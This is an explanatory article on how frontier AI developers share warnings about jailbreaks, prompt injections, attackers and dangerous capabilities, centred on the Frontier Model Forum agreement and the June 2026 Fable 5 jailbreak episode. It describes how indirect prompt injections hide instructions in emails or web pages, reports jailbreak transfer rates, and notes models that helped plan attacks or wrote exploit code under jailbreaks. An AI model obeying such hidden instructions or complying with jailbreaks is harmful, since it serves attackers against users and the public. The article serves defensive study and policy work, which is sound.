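# Threat and capability information sharing among frontier AI developers

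## What frontier AI developers can tell one another

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. In threat and capability information sharing, these companies warn one another about flaws in their models, people who attack or copy the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The practice is new and mostly voluntary. Its main venue is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry-funded non-profit whose members in mid-2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies also give governments some of this information, voluntarily or because a law requires it, and governments sometimes have information that the companies lack.

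Events in June 2026 showed how much can depend on who hears of a flaw. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported the finding to the federal government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, describes a call from Amazon to administration officials on the evening of June 11 and calls from at least five other companies that evening and the next morning. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer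 safeguards. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because, as IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* explains, it could not check every user's citizenship in real time. Fable 5 came back about two weeks later.

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious, writing in its statement on the order that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same level of capability. If that was right, the finding also mattered to OpenAI and any other developer with a comparable model. A jailbreak technique that works on one company's model can also work on another's, probably because developers train their models in similar ways and defend them with similar filters. When it does, a fix at one company leaves the others vulnerable until someone tells them about the technique.

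### Whom to tell, and what it costs

A company that finds such a flaw can tell the other developers, a government or the public. Other developers are the obvious recipients because only they can change the safeguards on their own models. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other member firms, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. But a company that warns a competitor does free security work for it and may reveal weaknesses of its own. A private warning also doesn't oblige anyone to act. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a warning from outside the industry. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request), with redacted evidence that the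 model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay independent researchers for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but both require a nondisclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer about a jailbreak that also affects its model.

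Unlike a competitor, a government can warn its own agencies or order a model off the market. However, a developer that reports a threat to the government loses control of what follows, and the developer under suspicion may learn little about the evidence against it. Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The two sides also disagree about what happened. White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously been told of a national security threat. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays both that claim and a *Wall Street Journal* report that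 officials had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company.

Officials may also question the sender's motives. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, its main cloud provider and a competitor. Press accounts did not make clear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at officials' request. A company can sincerely warn about a rival's product and still benefit from the warning, and an official who receives such a warning late on a Thursday has little time to assess the company's motives.

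Publication reaches every affected company and user at once and puts pressure on the developer to respond. It also reaches attackers, who can use the technique until a fix is ready. Software security settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected vendors privately, waits a limited time, usually a few months, and then publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a center at the Software Engineering Institute, has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs among all the affected vendors, so that no single vendor can suppress a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. They cite one existing program that comes close to the software norm, Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no nondisclosure agreement and leaves researchers free to tell other affected vendors.

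All of these choices would be easier if sender and recipient measured severity in the same way, but in June 2026 they did not. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, while Amazon and the administration treated it as a national security matter. Anthropic later conceded that the field had no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and it published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with industry partners. In November 2026 the Forum proposed another scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's scale to CVSS, the scoring system that software companies use to rank vulnerabilities.

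### Kinds of information

The Forum sorts what its members may exchange into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Fable 5 episode contained something of each.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a model or its safeguards that someone can exploit. Examples include Amazon's jailbreak and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something harmful. A developer that hears of a vulnerability can test its own model for it the same day.

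Threat information concerns people who try to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them. Much of it consists of threat indicators, the technical traces an attacker leaves, such as an account, an address or a pattern of requests. US officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method Amazon found. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it with the company. If officials had shared account names or request patterns, Anthropic and its competitors could have searched their logs for them.

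A capability of concern is a model ability that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattack or autonomous action. It need not involve a flaw or an attacker. Anthropic wanted to keep the public from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not, because that ability would help attackers even if every part of the model worked as intended. Other developers can learn from news of such an ability what their own next model may be able to do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) notes that a developer can revise its safety levels, or its policy on when to stop scaling up a model, in response to what another developer has seen. This category of information is also the most commercially sensitive, since it may describe an unreleased product.

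An incident is an event that has already happened, such as a thief copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a criminal using a jailbreak in a real attack, or a model breaking out of its test environment. An incident usually yields information of the other kinds, and it may create a duty to inform an authority.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing," "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) tries to separate the three terms with the following comparison.

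| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
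| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

A single attack can lead to incident response, incident reporting and information sharing. In a hypothetical case, a developer notices that a customer has got past its safeguards and is collecting instructions for malware. In response to the incident, its security staff block the account, look for related accounts and tighten the filter, perhaps with help from outside specialists. If the event meets the definition in a law or an agreement, the developer also reports it to the designated authority before the deadline. Separately, it shares the technique and the account details with other developers so that they can look for the same customer. It could have shared this information even if the attack had failed.

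The distinction matters most for failed attacks. Near misses and odd signals are valuable to other developers, but they seldom meet a legal threshold, and a law that covered all of them would overwhelm the authority with reports. The Forum therefore assigns them to voluntary channels. It also warns lawmakers against requiring companies to report simply because they took part in an exchange, since companies would then limit what they told one another. The Forum believes trust erodes quickly once participants expect a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss.

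The Forum is an interested party, because its members are among the companies that reporting laws bind, and the brief recommends that those companies help write the definitions. Its argument about near misses is still sound within limits, because companies will admit little in a setting where every admission triggers a regulatory deadline. But an authority that receives only reports above the threshold will not learn of the smaller events that came before a serious one unless companies choose to mention them. The Forum also points out that an office able to receive reports may have no staff able to act on them, a criticism that applies to both governments and companies.

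The Forum says it has no part in mandatory incident reporting in its slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The slides appear as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

### A model from cybersecurity

The idea of a standing exchange among competitors comes from cybersecurity, where firms in one sector usually share security warnings through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. The US government began to encourage such centers in 1998, and banks set up one of the earliest a year later. In a typical exchange, a bank that detects a fraudulent email campaign sends the center the addresses and files involved. Analysts there compare them with what other members have seen, remove the bank's name if it wishes, and circulate a warning marked to show how widely recipients may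 share it. The bank gives away little, since the warning describes attackers who threaten other members too and contains nothing about the bank's own loans or prices. Threat indicators about attacks on AI models are well suited to this kind of exchange, but capabilities of concern are poorly suited to it because the danger may come from a member's own product.

### The founding of the Frontier Model Forum

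Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) lists the Forum's aims as advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and supporting the use of AI to address large social problems. The founders invited other frontier model developers to join, and Amazon and Meta did in May 2024.

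Information sharing has been one of the Frontier Model Forum's purposes since it was announced. *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), OpenAI's copy of the announcement, included the exchange of information between policymakers and industry among the new body's purposes. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) quotes its mandate, which was to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders."

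The Forum's arrangement so far is narrower. Its members took some twenty months to sign a voluntary sharing agreement, in March 2025, and the agreement covers only them. In 2026 the Forum said that it intended to try exchanges with other frontier developers and was still exploring sharing with governments. Amazon's call to Washington therefore went outside the only formal channel it shared with Anthropic.

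### Four directions of flow

Information about frontier AI risks can travel between developers, from developers to governments, from governments to developers, and between governments.

Developers communicate through the Forum or personal contacts between their safety teams. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, at scale and against that company's terms of service. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* compares the effort to how cybersecurity firms regularly swap data on attacks. Sharing this information serves both the companies' commercial interests and their security interests, which probably makes it one of the easier things for them to share.

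Developers give governments voluntary briefings as well as the reports that laws require. A company can brief officials about its own model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did this several times before it released Fable 5. The government did not object at that stage. A company can also tell officials about another company's model, and information of this kind from Amazon and others led to the shutdown.

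Governments also have information to share with developers. Their intelligence agencies may know who is attacking a company, and their testers may have found flaws in its models. Reporting laws do little to get this information to developers, because in the Forum's scheme incident reports typically go one way, to the authority. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its order in writing, but Anthropic says it received the evidence behind the order only orally.

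Governments can also inform one another. In April 2024, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would share information about the models' capabilities and risks. A developer that briefs only its own government relies on such agreements for its warning to reach officials in other countries.

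## The Frontier Model Forum agreement

On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all six of its members had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Forum staff had spent about a year working out with the companies' technical experts and lawyers what the companies could exchange and what legal protection they needed. They had also practiced sharing published material. When OpenAI released reports on people misusing its models, for example, the Forum helped brief researchers doing similar work at the other companies.

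The agreement is voluntary, so a member that discovers something dangerous may keep it to itself. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that every member was party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The term "side agreement" suggests that the companies signed it separately from their membership terms. If so, the Forum could let another developer into the exchange without making it a member.

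The Frontier Model Forum has not published the agreement itself. Its web page *FMF Information Sharing* lists only three documents: the 2025 announcement, a progress update from February 2026 and an issue brief from May 2026. The Forum wrote all three, and nearly everything outsiders know about the agreement comes from them.

### What the agreement covers

Anything a member shares must relate to a vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern. The Forum defines threats as involving unauthorized access to a model or manipulation of it, so members can warn one another about a group trying to steal model weights or a customer using jailbreaks. A fraud ring that uses a chatbot to write persuasive emails without bypassing any safeguard would probably fall outside this definition, even if it held accounts with several developers.

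The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, not complaints about biased or inaccurate answers. The Frontier Model Forum names CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks as the main risks, and argues in its issue brief that channels designed for AI in general have difficulty with risks of this kind.

The announcement is inconsistent about capabilities. Its opening sentence refers to sharing information about "capability advances," while its list of categories has the narrower "capabilities of concern," meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The broader term would include advances that require no warning, such as writing better advertisements or running at half the cost. If the agreement covered every advance, members could use it to learn how far ahead their competitors were and what to expect from the next release, and such exchanges can break antitrust law. The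 Forum's later documents all use the narrower term or something close to it, so the opening sentence was probably loosely worded.

Even the narrower term leaves room for judgment. A model that gets better at finding software vulnerabilities is more useful to security firms but also more dangerous, and its developer has to decide whether the improvement is large enough to mention. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on biosafety thresholds that, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), specifies the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum has not said whether members use the same point to decide what to tell one another.

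### What a recipient may do with the information

The issue brief lists nine permitted uses, and a recipient may apply shared information only to these.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers and the traces they leave |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for example by fine-tuning on synthetic data |
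| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design automated tests and red-teaming exercises (staged attacks on a model) |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known methods such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning |
| Safety research | Advance research on AI safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
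| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting odd behavior, unauthorized access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Several of these entries overlap, and most repeat that the purpose must be safety or security. The list does not include making a model more capable, planning a release, setting a price or advertising against a competitor.

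The limits on how recipients may use shared information will be hardest to enforce in model training. A collection of successful jailbreaks is mainly useful for teaching a model to refuse them. But if a developer explains how its model became good at breaking into networks, a competitor could use the explanation to test its own model for the same ability, which the list allows, or to give its model that ability, which the list does not allow. Companies keep their training methods secret from one another, so the developer would have trouble finding out which the competitor had done. The Forum has not described any way to check for misuse or any penalty for it.

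The list also does not include passing the information to a government. These limits apply to recipients, so they would not have stopped Amazon from reporting the Fable 5 jailbreak to officials, because its own researchers had found the flaw. A member that had learned of the jailbreak through the Forum would apparently not have been allowed to report it to officials, unless the unpublished text makes an exception or a law required a report.

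### From discovery to use

If a tester at a member company finds a phrasing that gets the company's newest model to help with a step in making a biological weapon, the company may share the finding, since the Forum gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability and names biological weapons among the risks. The Forum has documented that the company may also decline to share, but not who in the company decides or how quickly. Presumably security staff propose sharing and lawyers approve it, because the Forum consulted both on the agreement. A cautious company would also want to fix its own model first, leaving the other developers exposed in the meantime.

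If the company goes ahead, it sends the finding through a channel that the Forum built. The February update describes the channel as legal and technical infrastructure for secure, confidential exchange. It also mentions "artifacts related to jailbreaks," which suggests that a submission can contain the actual prompt, not just a description. Forum staff may still act as go-betweens, as they did before the agreement. The Forum has not explained whether staff read or edit submissions, whether a sender can remain anonymous or choose its recipients, or whether every member receives every item.

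The documents are clearer about who receives a finding and what they may do with it. The issue brief describes bringing together the teams that build technical defenses against the covered risks, so the finding should reach people who can act on it. Such a team may run the prompt against its own model, add variations to its red-teaming, train a filter to recognize the technique, or fine-tune the model to refuse. All of these uses are permitted, but none appears to be required, and the Forum mentions no deadline for a fix or obligation to report back. If recipients don't report back, the sender doesn't learn whether its warning helped anyone, and the Forum can't count the results.

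### Results so far

In February 2026, eleven months after the announcement, the Forum reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer and more secure. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might make, such as a question about how a virus escapes the immune system. Developers have to decide how much their models should answer. The resources include datasets for evaluating models and documents on emerging practice for model outputs.

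These results are plausible, and the work on dual-use prompts is probably the most useful. Each company has to decide where teaching biology becomes dangerous help, and a company that decides alone may refuse too many scientists or help too many attackers. But the Forum gave no example of a flaw that one member reported and another then fixed. Its report implies that members exchanged all three kinds of information, but its examples are mostly about flaws and defenses, and none is a capability of concern.

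In its May 2026 issue brief, the Forum said that sharing "has led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms," but it didn't describe any of them. In its February update, it had said only that sharing supported members' efforts.

The Forum has not published how many items were shared, what categories they fell into or how many members contributed, so one company could have supplied nearly everything. It has not published response times either, though a jailbreak report is far more useful the day after discovery than three months later. The Forum has also not announced any outside review of the exchange. It does publish figures for other work. Its December 2025 annual report gives the number of recipients and the total sum for two rounds of research grants (12 recipients and $4 million, then 11 recipients and more than $5.2 million), but its page on information sharing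 has no numbers.

Confidentiality explains only part of this. Individual jailbreaks and attackers' accounts have to stay private, but an annual total would not help an attacker. A better reason for caution is that counts can mislead. Meserole urged Congress to favor "signal rather than volume," and a company that knew outsiders were counting might pad its record with trivial findings. That objection applies much less to publishing the typical time between a warning and a fix.

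In February the Forum promised to share more about the dual-use resources later in the year, and in May it promised more updates and lessons over the coming months. It had published no new document on the agreement by September 2026, judging by the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Meserole's testimony in June mostly repeated what the Forum had already said.

The Forum's most recent relevant work, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, describes a way to score cyber jailbreaks on the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to find, and how easy it is to use. Each score runs from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, and the capability score limits how far the other three can move the final rating. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from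 existing tools therefore rates low even if it is easy to use.

A shared scale could make the exchange more useful, because a recipient with twenty new jailbreaks needs to know which to fix first. Its success will depend on whether different companies give the same jailbreak the same score, which the Forum says it is still testing. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. The project seems to have begun outside the Forum. Around the start of July, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing a rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the Fable 5 episode. That rubric's four measures were nearly identical to the Forum's. The Forum has not said whether jailbreaks shared under the agreement informed its version.

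### Who runs the Forum and who belongs to it

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business associations. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, fees from member companies fund it, and an operating board of their representatives oversees Meserole. The annual report lists one board member per company. Most have titles in policy or public affairs, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy, and nobody from outside the member companies has a seat. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little compared with what its members spend on AI. The Forum also uses this money to publish technical reports and support research, so it can't have many analysts to spare for the exchange.

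The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole promised the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to agencies. These requests are reasonable, and he named no bill, but the member companies would want the same things.

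To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company several months behind the leaders can still qualify. The other conditions are stricter. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a candidate must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside safety research and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

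Several important developers remain outside the Forum, including Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and all the Chinese developers. The lack of a published safety policy does not explain every absence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, listed twelve developers with such policies in 2025. Six were not Forum members: xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Mistral and the Chinese companies were not on the list. It isn't publicly known which outsiders have applied, or whether the Forum has turned any away.

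The absence of other developers, including xAI, limits what the agreement can do. An attacker who can no longer get help from the six members' models can switch to another company's model, where a jailbreak the members have fixed may still work. The independent researcher whose warning to xAI got an automated reply had no formal channel to the company, and a member with the same finding would not have had one either.

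The Forum's planned pilot with other frontier developers could bring some of these companies into the exchange, but the Forum had not named a participant by early October. Chinese developers are the least likely to join, because members use the Forum partly to detect Chinese companies copying their models, and sharing their detection methods would help those companies avoid detection. Export control law could also complicate an exchange with any foreign developer. An American company such as xAI would be the simplest first participant.

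Membership does not appear to have changed since June 2026, when Meserole named the same six companies. The Forum has announced no departures, and no new members since Amazon and Meta joined. Its release on the jailbreak scale quotes executives from every member except Meta, but this is weak evidence that Meta has left.

### The case for narrow scope

The Forum defends the limits of its agreement on practical grounds. A narrow set of topics lets it bring together the specialists who work on those risks, and they will keep taking part if most of what they receive is useful. The Forum warns in its issue brief that under a vague mandate, participants can receive too many reports with no clear bearing on their work, and warnings can miss the people who most need them because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving them or acting on them. A security team that gets a few dozen relevant warnings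 a year will probably read them all, but it would soon start to skim if it got thousands.

Even so, critics can object that the members decide what the agreement covers, what to submit under it and what the public hears about the results. Outside observers have found the same weakness in the companies' other safety work. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that developers' published safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits." Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies dispute the severity of the jailbreaks researchers bring them, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave's organization tests models for many of these companies before release, so he is describing how they treat someone they already work with.

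The objection about evidence is the stronger one. Narrow scope does not explain why outsiders cannot judge how well the exchange works, though it is a good reason to keep irrelevant material out. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could read a sample of submissions, ask the recipients what they changed, and publish a short assessment without revealing any jailbreaks. The case for such a review will be stronger if the Forum admits more companies, because each new member would have to trust a channel whose record only current members have seen. Three current members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a separate body to set standards for testing and incident reporting, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

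## Sharing flaws in models and signs of attack

A warning about a jailbreak is useful to another developer only if the jailbreak also works on that developer's model. Researchers have measured how often this happens by taking attacks that succeeded on one model and running them on others. The success rates range from zero to about 80%, depending largely on which model the attack broke first.

### How often attacks transfer

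Some of the most detailed data come from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The user is the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker, but both exploit gaps in the training that should keep a model from doing harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers then selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on the same 13 models and two others.

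About 2.5% of these attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Only 44 of them had originally broken Opus 4.5, but those succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had originally broken Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models can succeed with simpler tricks that other developers have already trained against.

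If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the developer with the most robust model has the most valuable warnings to share and the least to gain from other developers' warnings. However, 44 attacks are a small sample, and participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make attacks seem to transfer between models more often than they do. Participants also knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker normally would.

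Jailbreak studies suggest that attacks developed on weaker models can still work on stronger ones. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on a small open model from Alibaba and ran them unchanged on other models. They worked 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and slightly more than 40% on two small open models from Meta and Google. The 21% for Sonnet 4.5 is far above the 1% in the competition, probably because the two studies used different kinds of attack and counted success differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compared many published attacks and found that the one that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Several attacks worked better on other models than on the one they were developed on.

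Jailbreaks transfer between models partly because the models are similar. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on all 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Jailbreaks always transferred well between highly similar models, but they also did so between some pairs that were not highly similar. A developer therefore can't dismiss a warning just because its own model is built differently.

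None of these numbers measures the chance that a jailbreak found at one Forum member will work at another. The studies used different attacks and mostly older models, and companies often add filters that researchers don't test. But running a known prompt takes almost no effort, so even a 20% chance justifies testing every shared jailbreak. The danger may also be higher than these rates, since an attacker whose first attempt fails can reword the prompt.

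### Disclosure when there is no patch

Coordinated disclosure relies on the vendor, once privately told of a flaw, to reproduce it, patch it and distribute the patch before the finder publishes. Each of these steps is harder when the flaw is in an AI model.

A vendor may fail to reproduce a flaw even when the report is accurate, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that models fail in "probabilistic, hard-to-predict" ways that traditional security approaches were never designed to handle. If an attack works one time in ten, a vendor that tries it three times will miss it about 73% of the time. A useful report therefore has to state how often the attack works and under what settings, and the vendor has to run the attack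 many times before rejecting the report.

Repair is a bigger problem. A programmer can correct faulty lines of code and show that the attack no longer works, but a model has no such lines to correct. Its developer can train it to refuse similar requests or add a filter that blocks them, but an attacker may find a phrasing that gets past both. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across nine models and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios, which led the organizers to suspect a weakness in the way models are trained to follow instructions. No developer could fix that within the few months that software vendors usually get to fix a flaw. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

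It is also harder to work out whom to tell about a jailbreak. Someone who finds a flaw in shared software can often look up which products use that software. No such list exists for jailbreaks, so the finder has to test other models to learn which developers need a warning. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would need the staff and access to do this testing. If it only forwarded reports, each recipient would have to guess whether the reports applied to its own models.

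Publishing attacks causes the most difficulty because it may never become safe. The competition's organizers therefore gave different groups different parts of the data. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government bodies that test frontier models, received all the data. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen, all of which had failed on every closed model.

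This protected users better than full publication would have, but it limited what companies could learn from attacks on each other's models. As the organizers describe the arrangement, OpenAI would not have received the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, even though at least 44% of them worked on GPT-5. Two governments ended up knowing more about the companies' shared flaws than any of the companies did. Anthropic could use the Forum's exchange to give other companies the attacks it received, if the competition's terms allow that.

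### The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers can also test each other's models for flaws directly. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on August 27. Each switched off some of the filters around its own models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The main tool was a Claude-based agent that played a user in long simulated conversations, which another copy of Claude scored. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events, when their instructions encouraged them to cooperate. In most cases a simple request was enough. OpenAI's o3, a model trained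 to reason before it answers, did about as well as Anthropic's models or better on most tests. Because Claude was both tester and judge, small differences between the companies' models mean little, and Anthropic did not emphasize exact comparisons.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests, although in one scenario Claude and o3 were about equal after OpenAI corrected for its automatic grader's errors. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. This reduced false statements, but their accuracy on the questions they answered was still low.

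One of OpenAI's tests was close to an exchange of jailbreaks. Its human testers had found conversations that got OpenAI's models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed these word for word on Claude. Both Claude models resisted them better than o3 did. OpenAI cautioned that this was to be expected, because the testers had developed the conversations against OpenAI's models and Claude might have weaknesses they never probed. The same caution applies to any developer that runs a competitor's jailbreaks on its own model and gets a good result.

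Both companies said they had learned from the exercise, but neither named a flaw it had fixed because of the other's tests. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. The exercise came too late to influence the release of any model it covered. It did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August.

OpenAI found the tests fairly simple to run, but Bowman and colleagues wrote that such exercises take substantial logistical work and would remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing test materials was easier to scale, since any developer can use them without first negotiating an agreement. Developers can publish tests of how models behave in difficult situations, but they still have to share working jailbreaks privately.

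### Matching attackers across companies

An attacker who uses several companies' models leaves traces, or threat indicators, at each company. A single trace seldom proves much, but finding the same payment card behind suspicious accounts at two companies suggests that one person or group controls them.

Companies that compare traces can detect attacks that each would miss alone. Suppose three developers each investigate any cluster of related accounts that sends more than 10,000 requests a day. An attacker who wants 18,000 answers a day sends 6,000 requests to each company. Each company sees a cluster well below its limit and does nothing. If the companies can tell that the clusters belong together and add up the traffic, the total of 18,000 exceeds the limit and triggers an investigation.

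For this to work, the companies have to share more than the clusters that trigger their alarms. If each reported only clusters above 10,000 requests, none would report the attacker's accounts. They would also have to compare smaller clusters, perhaps all those above 5,000 requests, and most of these would belong to ordinary customers. Each company could instead lower its own limit to 5,000 and catch the attacker without sharing anything, but it would then have to investigate many more innocent customers. Sharing lets the companies focus on fairly large clusters that appear at several of them.

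Real attackers do spread out their traffic. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI wrote that Chinese companies divide their activity among providers so that no single point of detection reveals it. The agencies recommended that model developers, cloud companies and services that resell model access compare what they see.

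Companies can use hashing to find a shared trace without exchanging customer lists. A hash function turns a value, such as an email address, into a string of characters that looks random. The same address always gives the same string, and nobody can calculate the address from it. The companies hash their suspicious addresses and compare the results. If two strings match, both companies have seen the same address, while addresses that appear at only one company remain unreadable.

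However, this protection is weaker than it looks, because a company can guess a value, hash the guess and see whether it matches. The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. Companies can add a secret key to the calculation to stop outsiders from guessing this way, but all members must use the same key for their values to match, so they can still guess each other's values. A stronger method called private set intersection lets two companies find the values they have in common without showing each other the rest, but it requires more computation and a more complicated system. The Forum hasn't published which method its members use, if any.

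Hashing also finds only exact matches. Changing one letter of an email address produces a completely different hash, and a habit such as sending requests in synchronized bursts has no single value to hash. Companies have to share such patterns as descriptions or detection rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions systems that recognize accounts by their behavior. Behavior is harder for an attacker to disguise than an address, though it is also easier to misread.

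### False matches and customers' privacy

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs in the joint advisory. They include accounts that run around the clock without the usual human pauses, new subscriptions that reach maximum use almost immediately, coordinated groups of accounts, and sudden changes in identifying details. A legitimate software company could easily produce the first three, for example by launching an automated service with twenty new accounts. If it bought access from three developers to compare their models, it would also look like the attacker in the example above.

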